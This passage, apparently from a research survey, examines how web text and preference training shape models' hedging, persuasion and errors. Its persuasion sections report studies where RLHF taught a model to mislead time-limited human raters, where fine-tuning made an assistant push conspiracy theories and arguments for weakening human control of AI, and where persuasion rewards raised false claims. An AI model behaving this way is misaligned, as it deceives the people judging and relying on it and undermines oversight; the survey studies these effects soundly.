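A forum user who writes "I think it's the belt" may be unsure, but may also be correcting someone politely or avoiding blame in case the repair fails. A model trained on the real reply learns to write "I think" in all three situations, although the phrase expresses doubt about the belt only in the first. The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word like "certainly" that strengthens a claim.

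### Why people hedge

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews what linguists know about hedging. People hedge more when the consequences are serious and when they talk to someone of higher rank, such as a manager, a teacher or a parent. Hedging also protects the speaker. Confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while people who hedged keep more of their listeners' trust.

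People in one study took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. Presumably they assumed the speaker was softening bad news. Across studies, "possible" has meant probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Hedging habits also differ between languages, fields and decades. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,652 articles in *Science*, which found that hedging declined between 1997 and 2021. The analysis linked the decline to a more promotional style of writing, so a model trained on recent papers could learn to sound more certain without better evidence.

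Thelwall also had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. Abstracts are often free to read when the full article isn't, so a web corpus may contain the confident version of a finding without the careful one. Thelwall didn't compare the model's ratings with human ones, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

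### Hedges and boosters in training text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted such phrases in the part of The Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table gives uses per million words:

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm sure", "It must be") | 280 | 104 |
| Uncertain ("It could be", "Maybe it's") | 222 | 436 |

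People asking for help sound more certain than the people giving it. The researchers read a sample of posts and found that askers often write "I'm sure" when admitting they don't know something, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Answerers often use "I think" to correct someone politely, as in "I think you meant to write...".

A reward model trained on these posts with in-batch negatives would probably learn this pattern and score hedged answers higher, partly because people are polite to strangers. Suppose the negatives contain equal amounts of question and answer text. The uncertain phrases then appear 329 times per million words among the negatives, so adding one of them to an answer raises its ideal score by about log(436/329), or 0.28. Adding one of the certain phrases lowers the score by 0.61.

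Zhou and colleagues also tested whether these phrases affect a model's accuracy. They added 50 different phrases to trivia questions, giving the model prompts to complete such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after hedges and 40% after expressions of certainty. On one of the four sets of questions, GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, at 82% and 79%.

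One explanation is that the model has learned from the web that people who write "I'm certain it's" often don't know the answer. This fits the Stack Exchange counts, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers trace the gap mainly to verbs that take a claim's truth for granted. For example, "We realize it's..." cut GPT-3's accuracy on capital cities to 14%, but that phrase is an odd way to begin an answer whether or not the writer knows it.

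Numbers that suggest certainty can also be used to express doubt. Of 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

Ulmer and colleagues found that the mix of hedges and boosters varies widely between news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers. They also examined four datasets of example answers for fine-tuning, and three contained more boosters than hedges. One of the three was UltraChat, which supplied the examples for self-play fine-tuning. Many of the words they counted can act as either a hedge or a booster, so the size of the imbalance is unclear. If it is real, a model could learn from these examples to sound more certain, before any rater has compared two answers.

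Models have also learned the link between rank and hedging. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen answering a monarch, the models almost always said how sure they were, often with both words and numbers. Without a role, most models used only words, only numbers, or neither. How well the stated confidence matched accuracy also varied greatly between roles. The prompts told the models to act out these relationships, so the test doesn't show how much rank affects ordinary conversations.

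### What happens when a model rewrites a hedged claim

When asked only to reword a text, a model can also change how sure the text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this certainty distortion in *From 'May' to 'Is'* and measure it as follows.

1. They collected 397 sentences that state scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports.
2. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings for a newspaper and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.
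3. GPT-5.4 mini compared each new sentence with the original, in both orders, and judged which one sounded more certain.

The models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings when paraphrasing and 44% to 75% when writing for a newspaper. For X-ray sentences, the figures ranged from 13% to 38% across both tasks. Most models made a claim more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain, though Llama 3.3 did the opposite with X-ray sentences. Many of the changes were slight, and counting only clear changes in the newspaper task lowered the range to between 4% and 16%.

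Small changes can add up, however. In one chain of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

The X-ray sentences started with more hedges, at 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they sounded uncertain, so 4.84 is not a typical rate for medical writing.

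Imitating journalists doesn't seem to fully explain why the models change certainty. When Belem and colleagues applied the same test to real news reports of the findings, certainty had changed in 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The journalists had different instructions and more context, so the comparison is rough. The changes were almost unrelated to the models' own beliefs about the claims. Post-training may have taught the models to prefer decisive wording, but the study didn't test this. Telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the average rate of changes in the newspaper task from 64% to 42%.

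These results also matter for methods like Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data, in which a judge model checks whether a prediction means the same as the real text. In the tests with scientific findings, GPT-5.4 mini gave conflicting verdicts on 7% to 18% of pairs when the order within the pair was reversed. People who compared such pairs agreed only weakly. A reward based on such judgements would be an unreliable guide to whether a hedge belongs in a sentence.

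### Raters, reward models and doubt

Preference data pushes in the opposite direction from the Stack Exchange answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with human feedback used more boosters. To find out why, they examined four datasets behind an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters hadn't favoured boosters.

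The reward model itself had a much stronger preference. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82 and answers with hedges −1.86.

Raters may be biased against uncertainty, as the researchers conclude, but they could have produced the same pattern by caring only about correctness. When the team tested nine assistants on multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53%, so raters who chose only on correctness would have rejected more of the hedged answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to treat a hedge as a sign of a mistake, and then penalise hedges in correct answers too.

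Later tests separate the two by keeping the answer the same. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a high or low confidence rating to identical responses. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the response was good or bad. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork family. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

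The problem persists in recent reward models and affects users. In an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters such as "certainly", and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A reward that scores plain statements higher therefore favours answers that people take to be confident, even if it doesn't favour boosters.

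Assistants also seem to hedge less than people do. In an experiment described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who gave advice on quiz questions used hedges about 40% more often than the models did.

Both teams that tested reward models also tried to correct them. Leng and colleagues trained theirs to give higher scores to high confidence on chosen responses and to low confidence on rejected ones. This improved calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a chosen response can be wrong, so the method can still reward misplaced confidence.

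Fein and colleagues measured the average difference between reward models' internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then removed the component of the activations along that difference. The corrected reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could pick the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Their average score on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. However, this correction makes hedging depend on which questions the reward model can answer correctly, and the assistant it trains may be able to answer more or fewer.

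### Whether models should hedge as people do

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate human ways of expressing uncertainty. Users already interpret a chatbot's words as they would a person's, so a model that follows different conventions is likely to mislead them. In the deafness example, if a model says that deafness is "possible" and means 30%, a listener who suspects it of softening bad news may infer a higher probability. Ordinary words can also be more honest than numbers, since "a 65% chance" suggests a precision the model may not have.

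The main objection is that a writer's hedging reflects the writer's knowledge, not the model's. The friends who inspected the squealing cars had no reason to hedge, but a model with only the description does. Conversely, a beginner on a forum may hedge about something the model can answer reliably. A model that copied human hedging exactly would be too confident in the first case and too cautious in the second.

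This is a strong objection to a real-continuation rule, but a weaker one to what Ulmer and colleagues propose. They criticise models for picking up habits from their training text, and want a model to use its hedges consistently, adapt them to the user and explain why it is unsure. A model could use "probably" to mean what people mean by it without copying their habits about when to use it. It is still unsettled which human conventions a model should keep. Softening a correction seems harmless if the user recognises it as politeness, but hedging to avoid blame doesn't help the person asking.

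### What calibrated hedging would require

For hedges to be calibrated, each one has to match how often the model is right when it uses it. For a hedge $w$, this means

$$P(\text{answer is correct}\mid \text{model writes } w)=c(w)$$

where $c(w)$ is the probability that readers take $w$ to express. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, the model should be right in about 70% of the answers where it writes "probably".

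People can judge how confident a phrase sounds, though not very precisely. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected 50,000 such ratings and kept only about a quarter after removing careless responses and ratings far from the average.

How often a model is right depends on the model, and neither real text nor ordinary preference data contains that information. Suppose one model correctly diagnoses 95% of squealing engines and another 60%. The first should say "It's the belt" and the second "Probably the belt". If a dataset pairs these two replies, no single label for the better reply is right for both models. A label that is right for one model can also become wrong as that model learns more about engines.

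A model's hedges might still be useful if it used each one consistently in its own way, for example by always writing "perhaps" when it was 80% sure. Users could learn what each hedge meant, or a program could translate it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models. They asked each question repeatedly and measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how few of its other answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge.

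Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice of "perhaps" over "probably" conveyed little about the model's confidence. The models ranked their expressions fairly consistently across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model they tested.

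Even a steady code would only show how consistent a model is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A developer also needs to check the answers and score them without rewarding guessing over "I don't know". Models can improve where this is possible. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to hedge if it was unsure, the average gap between its expressed confidence and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, fell from 48 percentage points to 34, which is still large. Fine-tuning a smaller model to express its confidence in words also helped.

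These methods work for trivia because someone can mark each answer right or wrong. For advice about a difficult coworker, a developer would first have to decide what it means for the advice to be right 70% of the time.

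## Persuasion: text written to move the reader

On a shop's page, a sales pitch usually follows the question "Is this mattress worth the price?" A rule that treats the real continuation as the right answer therefore scores a pitch highly there. It may also score a pitch highly when a customer asks an assistant the same question, or when someone asks about something other than shopping.

The ideal score under in-batch negatives shows how far context protects against this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shop pages make up 11% of a corpus. On those pages 90% of continuations are pitches, and on all other pages 2% are. Pitches then make up 11.7% of all texts, and the scores come out as follows:

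| Opening | Real continuations that are pitches | Score of a pitch | Score of any other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly from a shop | 90% | +2.04 | −2.18 |
| Clearly not from a shop | 2% | −1.76 | +0.10 |
| Equally common on shop pages and elsewhere | 46% | +1.37 | −0.49 |

Pitching stays tied to its context as long as the opening reveals that context. The mattress question doesn't reveal it, since shops and forum users both ask it. In the third row, the pitch gets the higher score even though most of the real replies aren't pitches. A pitch scores higher whenever shops supply more than 11% of the pages with that question, because 11% is their share of the whole corpus. Under plain likelihood, shops would have to supply about 55% of those pages for the pitch to score higher.

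### How much web text is persuasive

Linguists sort web pages into registers, kinds of text that people use in particular situations, such as news reports, recipes and song lyrics. One register, informational persuasion, covers advertisements and commercial sites. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier assigned 10.8% of the English part of a large web corpus to informational persuasion, 27.1% to informational description, 18.1% to narrative and 5.4% to opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons. Another 23.6% received several labels, so the share that contains some selling is probably higher than 10.8%. The classifier also makes a fair number of mistakes. Even on the languages it had learned from, it scored 77% on a measure that counts both missed and wrong labels.

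The share of persuasive text varies between collections. According to *Beyond the English Web* (2021), informational persuasion was among the four most common registers in Finnish, French and Swedish corpora, but relatively rare in an English one.

Developers also change the share of persuasive text when they select training data. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then worked out which mixture would give the best results on two standard tests. The best mixture for MMLU contained more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums. The best mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, contained many more tutorials. Quality filters shift the mixture too. When the researchers copied only the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces, they kept up to 84% of the filter's benefit. A developer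 can therefore change how much sales text a model is trained on without considering persuasion.

Test scores give developers a reason to cut advertising. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, pretrained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on each register and tested them all on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Some of the averages were:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
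|---|---|
| Unfiltered mixture | 45.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |

The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites did worse than guessing on one set of science questions. But adding opinion text to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study. A developer who selects text by its effect on benchmarks would remove shop pages but keep sermons and opinion blogs, whose writers also want to persuade readers.

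Myntti and colleagues measured only their models' abilities. Because the training setup was the same for each register, their models would suit a direct test of whether a model trained on advertising also pitches when asked neutral questions. Someone could ask the advertising model and the unfiltered one the same neutral questions and count the pitches in their answers.

### Whether persuasion spreads to other questions

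None of these studies isolates the effect on persuasion of treating the real continuation as the right answer. The nearest evidence comes from the fine-tuning experiments in *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025).

1. The researchers took 1,014 arguments for claims on harmless topics, after removing 280 that were deliberately deceptive.
2. They fine-tuned a Qwen assistant with 7 billion parameters to produce each argument in reply to its claim.
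3. They then simulated users who disagreed with one of 600 other claims, without telling the assistant to persuade anybody.
4. They recorded how often its first reply tried to talk the user into the claim.

The rate rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 59% to 72% for harmless matters of opinion, and from 25% to 33% for claims in favour of weakening human control of AI. It stayed about the same for controversial topics, at 78% before fine-tuning and 77% after. When one simulated user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the original assistant discussed both, while the fine-tuned one called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled".

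So a model fine-tuned to argue about harmless topics can go on to argue about harmful ones. But its training examples were all arguments, while web text also includes plenty of situations that call for a different kind of reply. The study also lacks a comparison model fine-tuned on neutral explanations, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from persuasion. Fine-tuning on stereotypically evil answers raised the conspiracy figure even further, to 70%. The simulated users had also all stated a strong opinion, which gives an assistant more to argue with than a neutral question does.

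In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) found large differences between how assistants and Reddit users persuade, which suggests that assistants did not simply absorb persuasion from the web. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general curiosity into questions, had five models discuss them with simulated users, and collected the most upvoted human replies to the same posts. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked every reply for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 99.96% of the models' turns and in 63.4% of the human replies.

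The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' turns and 22.6% of the human replies. An assistant that gives a reason for its advice therefore counts as persuading. People relied on negative emotions and their own experience more than the models did, and they sometimes used threats, which the models never did. These differences suggest that post-training strongly influences how assistants persuade, though the study didn't compare them with their base models.

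On these figures, a developer who used human replies to make an assistant less persuasive could end up teaching it mainly to stop giving reasons. If the human replies were labelled chosen and the assistant's rejected, a reply containing a logical appeal would score log(0.226/0.689) = −1.11. A reply with none of the 40 techniques would score about +6.8, because the models almost never wrote one.

### Changed minds on Reddit

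On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment persuades the poster, they reply to it with the symbol Δ (delta) and usually explain what changed their mind (*ARGUS*, 2026). This lets researchers see which replies worked.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) found that success in persuading the original poster was linked to the order in which people entered the discussion and how much they went back and forth with the poster. When they compared similar counterarguments to the same opinion, the relationship between a reply's wording and the poster's was a strong predictor of success. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) lists other features that researchers have examined, including politeness, sentiment, argument structure, and the use of anecdotes, testimony and statistics. It also lists factuality, but most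 of these features can appear in a false argument as easily as in a true one.

A real-continuation rule gives a reply the same credit with or without a delta, the mark a poster awards for a changed mind. Suppose someone posts that homework is useless. One commenter persuades the poster with an invented statistic, and another cites a sound study but fails to persuade them. Both comments are real, so the rule scores both above text from another thread. The rule rewards writing like a person who wants to win an argument, whether or not that person succeeds.

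A base model can still learn what persuades, because it also has to predict the poster's reaction, which is part of the thread.

A developer could go further and use the deltas as labels, marking successful comments as chosen and failed ones as rejected. Training would then favor the invented statistic over the sound study. The label would also be a crude measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who modify it and those who only concede a good point.

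### When the person being persuaded is the rater

Using deltas this way would be a form of preference training. Ordinary preference training has a milder version of the same problem, because a rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it is.

An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show the damage clearly. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to imitate existing answers and arguments about long stories, then trained it with reinforcement learning. People had three minutes to judge each answer. When the reward model was built from public comparisons of chatbots, people approved 9.4 percentage points more answers after reinforcement learning than before it, although the model was hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both times, people accepted 70.2% of its answers, up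 from 46.7%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious faults in this experiment. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. The model in training saw extracts so short that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The critics fixed both problems, switched to a newer Llama model and reran one of the three setups. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether people would still have been misled. The original result is weak evidence about normal preference training, but it suggests what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts. A rater who compares two diagnoses of an engine without seeing the car has a similar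 lack of information.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide better evidence, and they come closest to comparing imitation with a reward for changing minds. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers trained two Llama models in two ways. In the first, the models learned to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round. In the second, a reward model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the best one. They also compared two releases of GPT-4o that differed in OpenAI's post-training. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

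| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying persuasive dialogues | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer GPT-4o against the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The experiment in the first row applied a real-continuation rule to dialogues selected for their success, and it made the models no more persuasive. That counts in favour of imitation, with some reservations. Chatbots wrote the persuasive side of those dialogues, and some were larger than the models being trained, which may explain the gain in accuracy. The researchers also told every model to persuade, so the experiment can't show whether imitation makes a model start persuading without being asked.

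The loss of accuracy in the other two rows seems to be a side effect. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but the models and prompts that produced the most claims tended to produce less accurate ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A reward for changing minds may therefore lead to false claims, even though being false doesn't make them more persuasive, because the reward doesn't penalize them.

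Raters are also unlikely to discourage false claims in persuasive text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard more false claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard more true ones.

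The models' influence also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in conversations that the researchers followed up after 5 to 10 months. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, when its influence is strongest.

An assistant that learned from real replies to write as briefly as people do would probably lose much of its advantage in persuasion. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

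People resist false answers to some extent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant persuaded people in 81% of conversations when it argued for a true answer and in 48% when it argued for a false one. These people received no feedback. In another part of the experiment, the assistant gave hints instead of conversing, and people learned whether their answers were right. Their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while their reliance on helpful ones hardly changed. Developers could give raters the same kind of feedback, provided somebody knows the right answer.

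## Error: when the real text is wrong

A real-continuation rule doesn't need anyone to know the right answer, so it treats a mistaken page as correct. A model can pick up three different faults this way:

- Popular falsehoods: many people believe that light always takes the quickest path, so many pages state it.
- Mistakes that follow mistakes: a student who drops a minus sign in line 3 of a solution usually carries the error through to the last line.
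- Finished text without its drafts: the author of a published proof has deleted the failed attempts, so readers never see anyone notice an error and fix it.

### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It calls errors that a model learns by imitating people "imitative falsehoods". At the time, larger models did worse on the test because they had learned the mistakes in their training text more thoroughly, and the paper concluded that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem.

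*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the test, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Even base models seem to improve with size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance, and newer models have since overtaken it in general ability. But base models still scored well below assistants that did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. This suggests that models learn to reject popular myths more from post-training than from imitating web text.

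TruthfulQA scores need some caution because surface features can give away the right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's makers then released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that six surface features, such as length and the number of negations and hedges, are still enough to identify the right answer 68.9% of the time. Negations matter most, probably because the right answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. When the researchers removed the pairs in which these features most strongly gave away the answer, 14 open models kept roughly the same ranking, so the test seems to measure more than style.

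### When the original beats an edited copy

A developer can make rejected texts by changing one fact in each real text. Li and colleagues use a simplified model to work out when this teaches a reward model to prefer the truth.

Each statement in their model has a correct and an incorrect version. The same share $\eta$ of original statements is correct for every topic and opening. The edit always turns one version into the other, and the original always counts as chosen. When the original is wrong, the edit corrects it, and training penalises the correction.

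Let $\Delta$ be the correct version's lead in score over the incorrect one. The loss is

$$-\eta\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-\eta$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(\Delta)=\eta$. The best lead is therefore

$$\Delta^*=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

| Originals that are correct | Lead of the correct version |
|---|---|
| 90% | +2.20 |
| 60% | +0.41 |
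| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

Li and colleagues assume that more than half of the originals are correct, so the last two rows apply their formula outside that assumption. When 60% of originals are correct, the ideal score ranks the correct version first every time, even though two in five originals are wrong, but when only 40% are correct, it ranks the false version first every time.

Reinforcement learning against such a score widens the gap. With $\beta=5$ in the earlier formula for the best possible result of preference training, a model that started at 60% correct would end up at 92%, and one that started at 40% would end up at 8%.

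The result may be less bad than it looks, because it assumes only two versions of each fact. Most facts can be wrong in many ways, and changing a wrong date usually produces another wrong date. Suppose each edit picks evenly among all the other possible answers. By the same reasoning, the ideal score of an answer is the logarithm of how common it is among the originals, plus a constant. To score highest, the truth only has to be more common than any single falsehood. If 40% of pages are right and the rest split evenly between three wrong answers, the truth scores log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 higher than each of them. If the other 60% all repeat the same myth, the myth scores higher. Edited copies can therefore favor the truth when mistakes are scattered, but not when they are popular falsehoods like those *TruthfulQA* collects.

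It is generous to assume that every topic has the same share of correct statements. A corpus can be 90% correct overall but only 40% correct on one topic, and the high average doesn't help with that topic.

Variation between kinds of page also matters for in-batch negatives, which give right and wrong answers the same score only if $\eta$ is the same everywhere. Suppose half of the answers to a physics question come from university pages, where 90% are right, and half from forums, where 50% are right, so 70% are right overall. After a forum opening, the right answer scores log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 and the wrong one scores log(0.5/0.3) = +0.51. The reward model would score the mistake higher there because mistakes are more common on forums than elsewhere.

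The formula also assumes that the reward model can give any score to any text, and so can always tell which version it is scoring. Unlike a picture, which shows whether the fence is red, the opening of a text seldom contains the evidence for what comes next, so a text reward model must either have learned the fact already or favour the more common wording. It might also do better than the formula predicts, by learning to recognise true statements on subjects where most pages are right and then scoring them higher on other subjects.

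Li and colleagues found that, even with pictures, recognising a planted error is easier than comparing the errors a model makes on its own. Their scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but the heads trained on edited captions couldn't pick out the most accurate of 16 different captions.

### Mistakes that follow mistakes

A mistake in a text is evidence that its writer is careless. Suppose one writer in five is careless and gets 30% of steps wrong, while the others get 2% wrong. After one mistake, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 20% to 79%, and the probability that the next step is wrong rises from 7.6% to 24%.

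A model that predicts such writers accurately should therefore make more mistakes after seeing a mistake. A reward model trained with in-batch negatives could be worse, because after an opening with a mistake it would score another wrong step log(0.24/0.076) = +1.15 and a correct step −0.20, even though 76% of the real next steps are correct. If the model made the first mistake itself, this is the problem Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the person it is imitating.

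Early evidence came from code. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models unfinished programs containing code that was likely to become a bug. With a single potential bug, CodeGen-2B-mono's programs passed fewer than half as many tests as they did without one. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) points to a possible cause. Training data contains a lot of buggy code. Programmers later fix many of the bugs, but a model may learn the earlier version instead of the fix.

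Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a cleaner experiment.

1. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99.
2. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.
3. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong.
4. They measured how often the model got a later step right. A step counted as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

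Because of the last rule, carrying an old mistake forward didn't lower the score. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict the most likely next token. That fits the example of the careless writer, but they didn't vary how the models were trained, so the cause is a hypothesis. The problem may also extend beyond arithmetic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which models that made a mistake in a conversation didn't recover.

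### The missing drafts

A mistake in a published solution is usually one that the author missed, so the author wrote the rest of the solution as if it were correct. An author who had noticed the mistake would have fixed it and left no record of the fix. Edited writing therefore contains very few examples of what a model should do after making a mistake, even when nearly all of the writing is accurate.

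Forum threads and the revision histories of programs preserve corrections, but a rule that rewards the real continuation rewards the bug in the old version of a file just as it rewards the fix in the new one. A model developer could instead pair the two versions and mark the fixed one as preferred. This would turn real text into preference data, using the programmer's decision to change the code as the judgement.

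Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP instead have the model write its own reasoning before each prediction. The reward for that reasoning still depends on the published text, but the model practises the kind of reasoning that authors leave out.

Writing out the intermediate steps helps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten separate times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. In Sinha and colleagues' task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four additions in one turn without writing out its steps, while R1 did more than 100.

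These comparisons don't show that a model learns to correct itself by reading other people's corrections, because reasoning models also get extra training and more computation per answer. To test this directly, someone could train two copies of a model on the same solutions, leave the abandoned attempts and corrections in for only one, and then plant mistakes in the work of both.

### Why accurate text still produces errors

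Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would still make things up if every page it trained on were true, so removing bad pages would not be enough to prevent these errors. They argue this by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of recognising one.

Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. The training text contains only statements from $V$. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Test this classifier on a mixture of half real statements and half random errors. Then

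$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}\;-\;\frac{|V|}{|E|}\;-\;\delta$$

The proof relies on a model's probabilities adding up to one. If valid statements get too little probability, errors must get the rest. If the model gives an error enough probability to misclassify it as valid, it will also write that error fairly often.

The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text. Next-token prediction pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could predict better by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

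No pattern in the text connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday that never appears in its training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear on many pages.

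An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had a similar result for a simpler case. The newer proof also covers questions and allows the training text to include "I don't know", so adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus doesn't solve the problem.

The theory doesn't explain every invented fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers note that models often make up references to books and articles, even though people usually mention a publication in several places. They suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store lists of publications.

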